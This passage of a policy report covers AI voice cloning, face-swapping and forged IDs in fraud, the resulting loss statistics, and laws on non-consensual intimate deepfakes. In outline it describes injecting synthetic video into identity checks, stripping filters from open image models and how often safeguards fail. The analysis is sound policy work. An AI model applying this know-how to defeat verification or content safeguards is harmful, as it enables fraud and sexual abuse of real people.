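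The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, which would have been just as illegal if a human impressionist had voiced the calls. It also fined a phone company that had carried the calls, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. A state jury acquitted Kramer of every criminal charge in June 2025, although he admitted creating the calls, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

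Three voters and the League of Women Voters also sued him. According to a court paper published by the League of Women Voters (2025), all three voters realised the voice was not Biden's and voted anyway. People who sue are hardly typical of everyone who answered the phone, so their response is weak evidence of how many others the call fooled. Kramer never appeared in court. The League reports that the judge awarded the three voters damages and permanently barred him from running similar deceptive calls.

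ElevenLabs introduced its blocked list in response to this call, but the list did not stop Biden's voice from being cloned on other companies' services. In 2026, the Consumer Federation of America's testers cloned his voice on Speechify and had the clone read the same message Kramer had sent.

### Faces on video calls and in identity checks

Live face-swapping software replaces the face in each frame from a person's camera and sends the result to a video call. People have used face-swapping for films, jokes and satire for years, and volunteers publish free programs for it. Scammers use it mainly to fool a bank's software or a person on a call.

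UNICRI's *Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), from the United Nations institute that studies crime, says that criminals have used interactive deepfakes on video calls, including in an attempted fraud against the advertising group WPP. An FBI agent who investigates romance scams, quoted in Hassan's letters, describes criminals who offer to talk by phone and use AI to disguise their voice or appearance. Neither account identifies the model involved.

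Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges often let new customers open an account by photographing an identity document and then looking into their phone's camera. Software compares the two faces and tries to confirm that a live person is present. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes how criminals attack this check. They obtain a stolen or AI-generated document, make a video with a matching face, and feed it to the software as if it came from the camera. Infosecurity Magazine's *World Economic Forum* adds that criminals increasingly target financial services and cryptocurrency firms.

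Some sellers advertise openly for this purpose. The security company Group-IB collected more than 300 posts on Telegram and criminal forums between 2022 and September 2025 that mentioned terms such as "deepfake" and "KYC", short for the "know your customer" checks that banks run. Biometric Update reports its price ranges:

| What the sellers offered | Price |
|---|---|
| A deepfake image made to order | $10 to $50 |
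| A ready-made synthetic identity | Up to $15 |
| Rental of face-swapping software | $1,000 to $10,000 |

The 300 posts over almost four years average about seven a month, a modest number, though Group-IB can't have seen every private channel. An advertisement also doesn't prove that the product works, and some buyers may have been cheated. The rental prices are better evidence of a real trade, since few people would keep paying thousands of dollars for software that banks always detect.

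Face-swapping also threatens checks that a person has consented to the use of their likeness. A careful provider might ask the person depicted to agree on camera, but this check, like a bank's, relies on a live face as proof that the person is there. A criminal who can feed a false video to a bank could try the same with a provider. If this worked, the provider would record consent from someone who was never asked.

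A bank can test whether the video comes from a camera, or require a branch visit for risky accounts. On calls between people, the video company is the only firm that can check every frame. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at the University of California, Berkeley, told IT Brew that such companies have the money to work out how to protect their users.

### Forged identity papers

A film-maker who needs a prop may ask an image generator for a passport, and so may someone opening a bank account in a false name. Several providers ban the second use, but it is hard to judge from what they publish whether their image filters enforce the ban. OpenAI's test results for ChatGPT's image generator, for example, give no separate failure rate for identity cards or receipts.

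The main criminal case concerns OnlyFake, a website that sold pictures of fake identity documents until 2024. Its operator, Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty in New York in February 2026 and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. Customers could choose a driving licence from any American state or a passport from about 56 other countries, according to *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). They could have it look like a scan or a photo of a card lying on a table. The site produced at least 10,000 documents, sold packages of up to 1,000, and took payment in cryptocurrency.

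Journalists have treated OnlyFake as an AI crime. *Ukrainian hacker pleads guilty to running OnlyFake AI ID scam site* (Paganini, 2026) calls it AI-driven, but the prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention AI. According to Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*, Nazarenko claimed to use neural networks. He had a commercial reason to say so, because it made the product sound new. A program that typed a customer's details into a stored template could have offered much the same options.

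Other forgers manage without AI. Customs officers stopped Miguel Angel Guevara-Murillo at the Canadian border in July 2025 and found a laptop, a scanner, a card printer, blank plastic cards and a paper cutter in his car. He pleaded guilty to possessing equipment for making false documents, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of New York. He made physical cards, which an image generator can't do on its own.

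OnlyFake's customers needed only a picture of an ID, because many financial firms accept such pictures as proof of identity. That practice made the forgeries valuable, regardless of how Nazarenko produced them. A firm that reads the chip in a passport or checks the passport number with the issuing government doesn't have to decide whether a photo is genuine.

### Which kind of software the deception needed

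Only the Biden call can be tied firmly to a hosted model with weak checks.

| Case | What made the fake | Evidence about the software |
|---|---|---|
| Biden robocall, 2024 | A hosted model, ElevenLabs | Analysis of the audio and the maker's own account |
| Calls to three New Hampshire families in a bail scam | Unknown, possibly a cloned voice | Victims thought they recognised a relative |
| Face swaps sold for identity checks | Specialist software, perhaps built on an open model | Sellers' advertisements, which don't settle what is inside |
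| OnlyFake, 2021 to 2024 | Unknown, either AI or templates | The seller's claim, which prosecutors did not repeat |
| Guevara-Murillo's cards, 2025 | A scanner and a card printer | Equipment in his car |

The bail scam shows how little evidence investigators may have. Hassan's letters report that a New York man went to prison for his part in taking about $20,000 from the families, and that one victim described hearing a son's voice "full of terror". That voice may well have been a clone, but callers were running this scam before voice cloning existed, and a frightened parent on a bad line can mistake a stranger for their child. Without a recording, nobody can test whether the voice was cloned.

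Even accounts of older business frauds are less certain than they sound. According to the letters, a cloned voice tricked a British energy company's manager into wiring more than $240,000 in 2019, but the headline of the *Washington Post* article they cite says only that thieves "reportedly" used voice-mimicking software.

Cases like these probably overstate the role of hosted models relative to open ones, because a hosted service keeps records that can help identify a customer. Open voice models are available, including copies of the one Microsoft withdrew in 2025. Hassan's letters quote researchers at the security company NCC Group, who found that people with limited skill and money could already clone voices in real time.

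Better checks by the companies that host the models would stop someone like the magician, who needed a recording by the afternoon and had no reason to learn to run a model himself. They would also leave a record of his attempt. They would not stop people who run models themselves.

### What the loss figures count

In its report for 2025, the FBI counted AI-related online fraud separately for the first time. It found 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land. These made up about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

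iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the bureau warned the AI figure might be too low. Victims can't report a clone they didn't notice. But the figure could also include cases where the scammer didn't use AI. About $632 million of it came from investment scams. *The AI Deception Machine*, Winters's (2026) written testimony to a Senate committee, explains that these scammers often promise that an AI program will trade cryptocurrency for the investor. A victim would naturally mention AI in a complaint, even if the scammer had used only an ordinary website. The other $261 million covers all other AI-linked fraud, including fake voices, faces and documents.

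Surveys can count the same victim more than once. In one by the security software company McAfee, cited by IT Brew, 25 per cent of 7,000 people had encountered a voice-cloning scam or knew someone who had, so several respondents could have had the same victim in mind. Forecasts are even less exact. Hassan's letters quote a prediction by the consultancy Deloitte that generative AI could enable up to $40 billion of fraud a year in the United States by 2027, about 45 times what the FBI counted in 2025. The two figures may not be comparable, since many victims never complain to the FBI.

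Winters says AI is not the only cause of scams but argues that losses have "exploded" since generative AI went on sale, which he dates to the end of 2023. The FBI totals he cites don't show faster percentage growth after that date. Reported losses grew by 81 per cent between 2021 and 2023, from $6.9 billion to $12.5 billion, and by 67 per cent over the next two years, though the increase in dollars was larger in the second period.

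## What do laws require of providers, hosts and open developers?

Companies that clone voices or edit photos have mostly chosen their own safeguards. On 2 December 2026 the EU made safeguards compulsory for one kind of deceptive media by banning AI systems that make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers audio only if it is sexual, so it does not cover voice fraud.

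Other governments regulate different groups. American federal law applies mainly to people who publish intimate images, British law also punishes people who make them, and Chinese rules require AI providers to police their users.

### What the EU ban covers

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amends the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The amendment forbids anyone to market, put into service or use an AI system that makes realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent".

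Under the ban, a picture is "intimate" only if it shows sexual activity or certain parts of the body, such as the genitals, exposed buttocks or exposed female breasts. A system that only puts women in bikinis therefore doesn't break the ban, although Grok's bikini pictures helped bring it about.

"Realistic" refers to the person, not the scene, so a believable nude of a colleague standing on the moon counts, but a cartoon of her doesn't. The text doesn't exempt pictures labelled as fake. An app may brighten an existing nude or change its background, as long as it doesn't expose more of the body or alter the sexual activity.

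The ban on child abuse material applies even without an identifiable victim. INHOPE, a network of hotlines for reporting such material, explains in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that the new rules respond partly to synthetic images that don't start from a photo of any child. It adds that banning the systems does not remove pictures already online.

A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate probably doesn't break the AI Act. Its ban on use applies to "deployers", which excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Prosecuting them depends on national criminal law. A separate EU directive gives every member state until June 2027 to criminalise publishing sexual deepfakes, but doesn't require a ban on making them in private.

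### When a general-purpose system breaks the ban

A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system intended to make such images without consent. It also breaks the ban if its system has some other purpose but meets both of these conditions:

- making such images is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require significant technical modification;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

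Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, explains that for chatbots and other general tools, the ban applies only to the part of the system that generates the forbidden material. A general image editor may therefore keep the ability to draw nudes, as long as its safeguards stop users from undressing real people with it.

The regulation's introduction lists possible safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, detecting abuse, and acting on complaints. It treats them as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. For a system meant to make intimate images, the safeguards should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent, a requirement that a box ticked by the customer is unlikely to satisfy.

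No numerical threshold defines "reliably". In OpenAI's tests of its second most recent image generator, about 0.5 per cent of adversarial sexual prompts produced a forbidden image. If each attempt were independent, a user who tried 100 such prompts would have about a 41 per cent chance of getting at least one forbidden image (1 − 0.9948¹⁰⁰). A regulator could call that filter reliable because it stops nearly every attempt, or unreliable because a persistent user has a fair chance of getting past it.

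### Open weights, variants and hosting sites

The AI Act's bans apply to free and open-source systems, but many of these systems are exempt from its other duties. According to the new regulation's introduction, a developer's response to misuse should be reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source. An open developer might therefore only have to publish a safer version, since it can't make anyone install it.

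It is less clear whether the ban covers bare weights. The ban applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A developer that publishes only weights could argue that it has not supplied a system. That argument is harder to make if the package includes a program for generating pictures.

Lawyers will also dispute what counts as "significant technical modification". Deleting a filter can take a minute, and training a variant to produce one person's likeness can take 15 minutes. If regulators consider such changes significant, a base model's developer faces little legal risk from what users do with it. Otherwise, developers would need safeguards that survive these changes, and no safeguard reliably survives retraining.

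According to Köver, someone who strips the safeguards from an open model creates a new system and is responsible for it. AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation, had asked for this rule before the EU settled the text. In its policy brief *Addition to the AI Act*, it feared that careful open developers would otherwise be liable for other people's abuse (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026). The rule is less useful against hobbyists. The AI Act defines supplying a system as a commercial activity, even when the system is free, so a person who shares a variant purely as a hobby may fall outside the ban.

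Hosting sites are another uncertain case. "Placing on the market" means the first supply of a system in the EU, which describes the uploader better than the site that stores the file. Hugging Face's Spaces are harder to classify, because users write the apps but Hugging Face provides the computers that run them.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host can lose its protection from liability if it learns of illegal content and leaves it up. A model advertised for undressing women is a strong candidate for removal under that rule, much more so than a general image editor.

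The Commission published draft guidelines on the ban on 2 December and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. The final version may settle some of these questions for regulators, but courts can still interpret the law differently.

### Other EU duties on open developers

Developers of general-purpose models must also document their work and meet other obligations, whether or not their models can generate nude images. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that a developer is exempt from some of these obligations if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, publishes the weights, architecture and usage information, and doesn't charge for the model. Models that the EU classes as posing a systemic risk don't qualify. FLUX.2 [dev] probably doesn't either, because its licence isn't recognised as open-source.

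Someone who modifies a general-purpose model may take on these duties, particularly if the extra training takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A small add-on trained on one graphics card takes far less, so its maker could break the ban on NCII systems without having to meet a model developer's paperwork duties.

Since August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

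Providers of generative systems must also put a machine-readable mark on synthetic pictures, video, text and sound, including cloned voices. The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December. The duty applies to open-source systems too, but a user who runs the software at home can delete the code that adds the mark.

### Who enforces the ban, and how large a fine could be

National authorities enforce most of the ban. In Germany, this is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal telecoms and energy regulator, which has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work, Köver reports. The Commission's AI Office handles systems embedded in the largest platforms and search engines and, with some exceptions, systems made by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they are built on. It would therefore supervise Grok on X, while a national authority would normally supervise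 a nudify site running Alibaba's Qwen.

People can complain to these authorities or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones, as Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A nudify company with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000, while a technology group with €10 billion would risk €700 million. The lower limit protects honest start-ups, but it also lets some of the firms the ban targets absorb the fine as a business cost.

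On the day the ban began, the Commission also requested information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act. It asked whether they had assessed the risk of fuelling violence against women, and how they stop users, including children, from downloading illegal apps. The answers could lead to a formal investigation, though the request itself isn't an accusation. The Commission can make these requests because the four services are among the largest in Europe. Smaller sites have no equivalent duty to assess such risks.

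### The American rule on published images

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish real or AI-generated intimate images of someone without their consent, or to threaten to do so. For a fake image of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The act does not regulate the tools used to make these images, and it does not make it a crime to create a fake nude without publishing it or threatening to.

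The criminal part covers a fake only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture. It may therefore not cover a crude fake, even though such a fake can humiliate the person in it.

Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that carry users' posts have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements. The 48 hours start only when someone makes a request, so the victim first has to find the image. Nudify services that send their results privately to customers don't publish anything she could find.

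### British law on making, sharing and removal

In England and Wales, sharing a fake intimate image without consent has been a crime since January 2024. In June 2025, Parliament passed a law that also made it a crime to create such an image or ask someone else to, but it took effect only in February 2026, after the Grok episode. The 2025 law applies to private users, whom the EU ban and the Take It Down Act do not cover.

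Platforms and search engines have duties under the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces. Shultz and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that newly enacted British rules require platforms to remove intimate deepfakes within 48 hours, as in the United States. EU law sets no fixed deadline.

In December 2025 the British government also announced a ban on nudify apps. It chose the Crime and Policing Bill to create an offence of making or supplying them. Parliament's approval may not bring the offence into force immediately, because ministers often set the starting date afterwards, as they did for the offence of creating the images.

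### China's orders to providers

China makes providers responsible for what their users do. Under rules on synthetic media in force since January 2023, a provider must verify users' real identities and check what they enter and what the system produces. If a tool edits faces or voices, the provider must prompt users to tell the person depicted and get that person's separate consent, but users can ignore the prompt.

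Rules for public generative AI services followed in August 2023. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model, and report it to the authorities. The provider must also warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law, and keep records. App stores must check that synthetic-media apps have completed the required safety assessments and registrations.

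These duties would make an anonymous nudify service very difficult to run legally in China. But the same rules ban political speech the government dislikes, and a provider that knows every user's name can report dissidents as easily as abusers. The rules cover only services offered to the public in China, so they don't stop a foreign site from running a Chinese open-weight model.

### Whom each law binds

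The table covers the main laws described above and leaves out American state law.

| Who | EU | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the image | Professional users under the AI Act, others under national law | Only if they publish or threaten to publish | Crime to create, request or share in England and Wales | Civil law forbids violating someone's likeness by digital forgery |
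| Provider of the tool | Ban, unless safeguards are adequate or the person consents | No duty in the Take It Down Act | Planned offence of making or supplying nudify tools | Must identify users, check content and report violations |
| Model-hosting site | Must deal with illegal content it knows about; its position under the ban is unsettled | No duty over model files in the Take It Down Act | Duties over illegal content that users post | Duties if it offers AI services to the Chinese public |
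| App store or search engine | Largest ones must assess and reduce risks | No specific duty in the Take It Down Act | Search engines must limit illegal results | App stores must check AI apps' paperwork |
| Publisher of users' posts | Must act on notices, with no fixed deadline | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request | Removal within 48 hours, according to Shultz and colleagues | Must remove illegal content and report it |

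### A fictional site outside the EU

Suppose a company with no office or money in the EU downloads an open image editor, deletes its filter and sells fake nudes through a French-language website. A man in Lyon uploads a photo of a colleague, pays by card and posts the result on a large social network.

The company has clearly broken the ban. INHOPE notes that the AI Act can apply to foreign providers that offer their systems in the EU, and this company intends its system for undressing people. A French authority could fine it, but would struggle to collect the money or even find the owner. Shultz and colleagues describe the same problem with EU privacy law, which requires foreign operators to appoint a representative in Europe but can rarely be enforced against those who don't. As a last resort, authorities can order internet companies to block the site, but it could then reopen at another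 address.

The customer is easier to prosecute. France has a specific law against sexual deepfakes, and the bank and the social network may have records of him. The police still need a complaint and enough evidence to connect him with the picture.

The social network must deal with the image once the colleague reports it. If the network also operates in the United States, a request from a victim there could require it to remove an image within 48 hours. Google must consider whether its search results send people to such sites. Both companies have staff and assets within reach of a European regulator, although neither made the picture.

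The editor's developer probably isn't responsible, because it supplied a filter and the company removed it. The developer might be responsible if the editor had come without safeguards, or if regulators decided that deleting a filter is too small a change to shift responsibility. The hosting site can delete its copy of the editor, but the company already has one.

The web host, domain registrar and payment company can do the operator real damage, but the ban gives them no specific duty to look for such customers. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to impose that duty on them and on app stores. They also propose making companies liable for failing to prevent abuse, on the model of British law. These changes would reach more of the offshore trade than larger fines for operators who can't be found.

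Privacy regulators could help across borders. Digital Watch's *EDPS and regulators unite to address misuse of AI imagery across jurisdictions* describes a joint warning about such tools from authorities in 61 jurisdictions. However, the warning gives them no new powers, and the operator can base itself in a country whose regulator did not sign.

### Objections to the laws

Critics of the EU ban can fairly object that providers don't know what "adequate" safeguards are. The usual reply is that a fixed list would soon be out of date, while a standard tied to the state of the art rises as filters improve. Such a standard works fairly well for hosted models, whose providers can compare their filters, but it is much less helpful for open weights. Most developers of open video models report no technical safeguards at all, so the standard will be low if regulators compare open developers only with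 each other, and no open developer could meet a standard based on OpenAI's safeguards.

The laws may also lead companies to block lawful material. An American platform risks a penalty if it leaves up an image it should have removed, but the Take It Down Act protects it if it removes a lawful one in good faith. If it considers the penalty 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful removal, it has an incentive to delete anything with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being non-consensual intimate imagery. People could exploit this by reporting lawful pictures they dislike. The Act requires a signed request, contact details and a statement of good faith, which deters casual abuse, but its 48-hour deadline for removal leaves little time to investigate.

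EU lawmakers answer the same objection by pointing to the ban's narrow scope. The ban excludes imaginary people, non-realistic art and consensual images, and it allows medical uses and virtual clothes-fitting. A provider that fears a fine may still block lawful nudes, since the ban does not penalize providers for blocking too much.

Small open projects, by contrast, have no lawyers and can't monitor their users. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann support the ban but want extra protection for open developers who take reasonable precautions. Köver reports a related fear that broad liability would stifle research and leave the market to a few large companies. The final text partly addresses these concerns, because the standard for safeguards depends on the particular system and how it is released. A small team can also filter its data and test its model before release, though both cost money.

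Member states have been slow to appoint authorities to enforce the ban. The EU's regulation cites these delays as one reason for postponing other parts of the AI Act until 2027 and 2028. Germany's regulator took on its role only in the summer of 2026. In the meantime, the AI Office can act against the largest companies and victims can sue, but neither can replace a national authority with the staff to pursue dozens of small sites. Most of the biggest nudify sites were still open to European visitors on the morning the ban took effect.

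### Why auditors want to test with donated photos

To enforce the ban, an authority has to know whether a site's safeguards work, and outside testers could help. But a tester who generated a picture of a real person without their consent would be committing the abuse they are investigating, and a test with an invented face can't show that a site broke the ban.

Mantzarlis proposes a legal safe harbour for donated photos, under which a tester would upload a donor's picture as an ordinary customer might. If the site produced a nude without contacting the donor, the test would show that it had no working check on consent for that request. The site might argue that the donor had agreed, but it could not have known that when it made the picture.

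The ban on use applies only to images made without consent, so the donor's agreement may already keep such a test outside it. Testers would still take a legal risk, because consent has to be specific and informed, and nobody can tell a donor exactly what an unknown site will produce or where it will send the photo. The tester may also break the site's terms, privacy law or a national criminal law written without researchers in mind. A safe harbour could set out what donors must be told, who may run the tests and how they must store the results.

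The introduction to the EU regulation allows for legitimate testing of whether a system complies with the ban on child abuse material, where national law provides a defence. It has no matching passage for intimate images of adults. Lawmakers may have thought consent made one unnecessary, but without such a passage, each tester has to work out from the laws of 27 countries whether using a donated photo is enough to make the test lawful.
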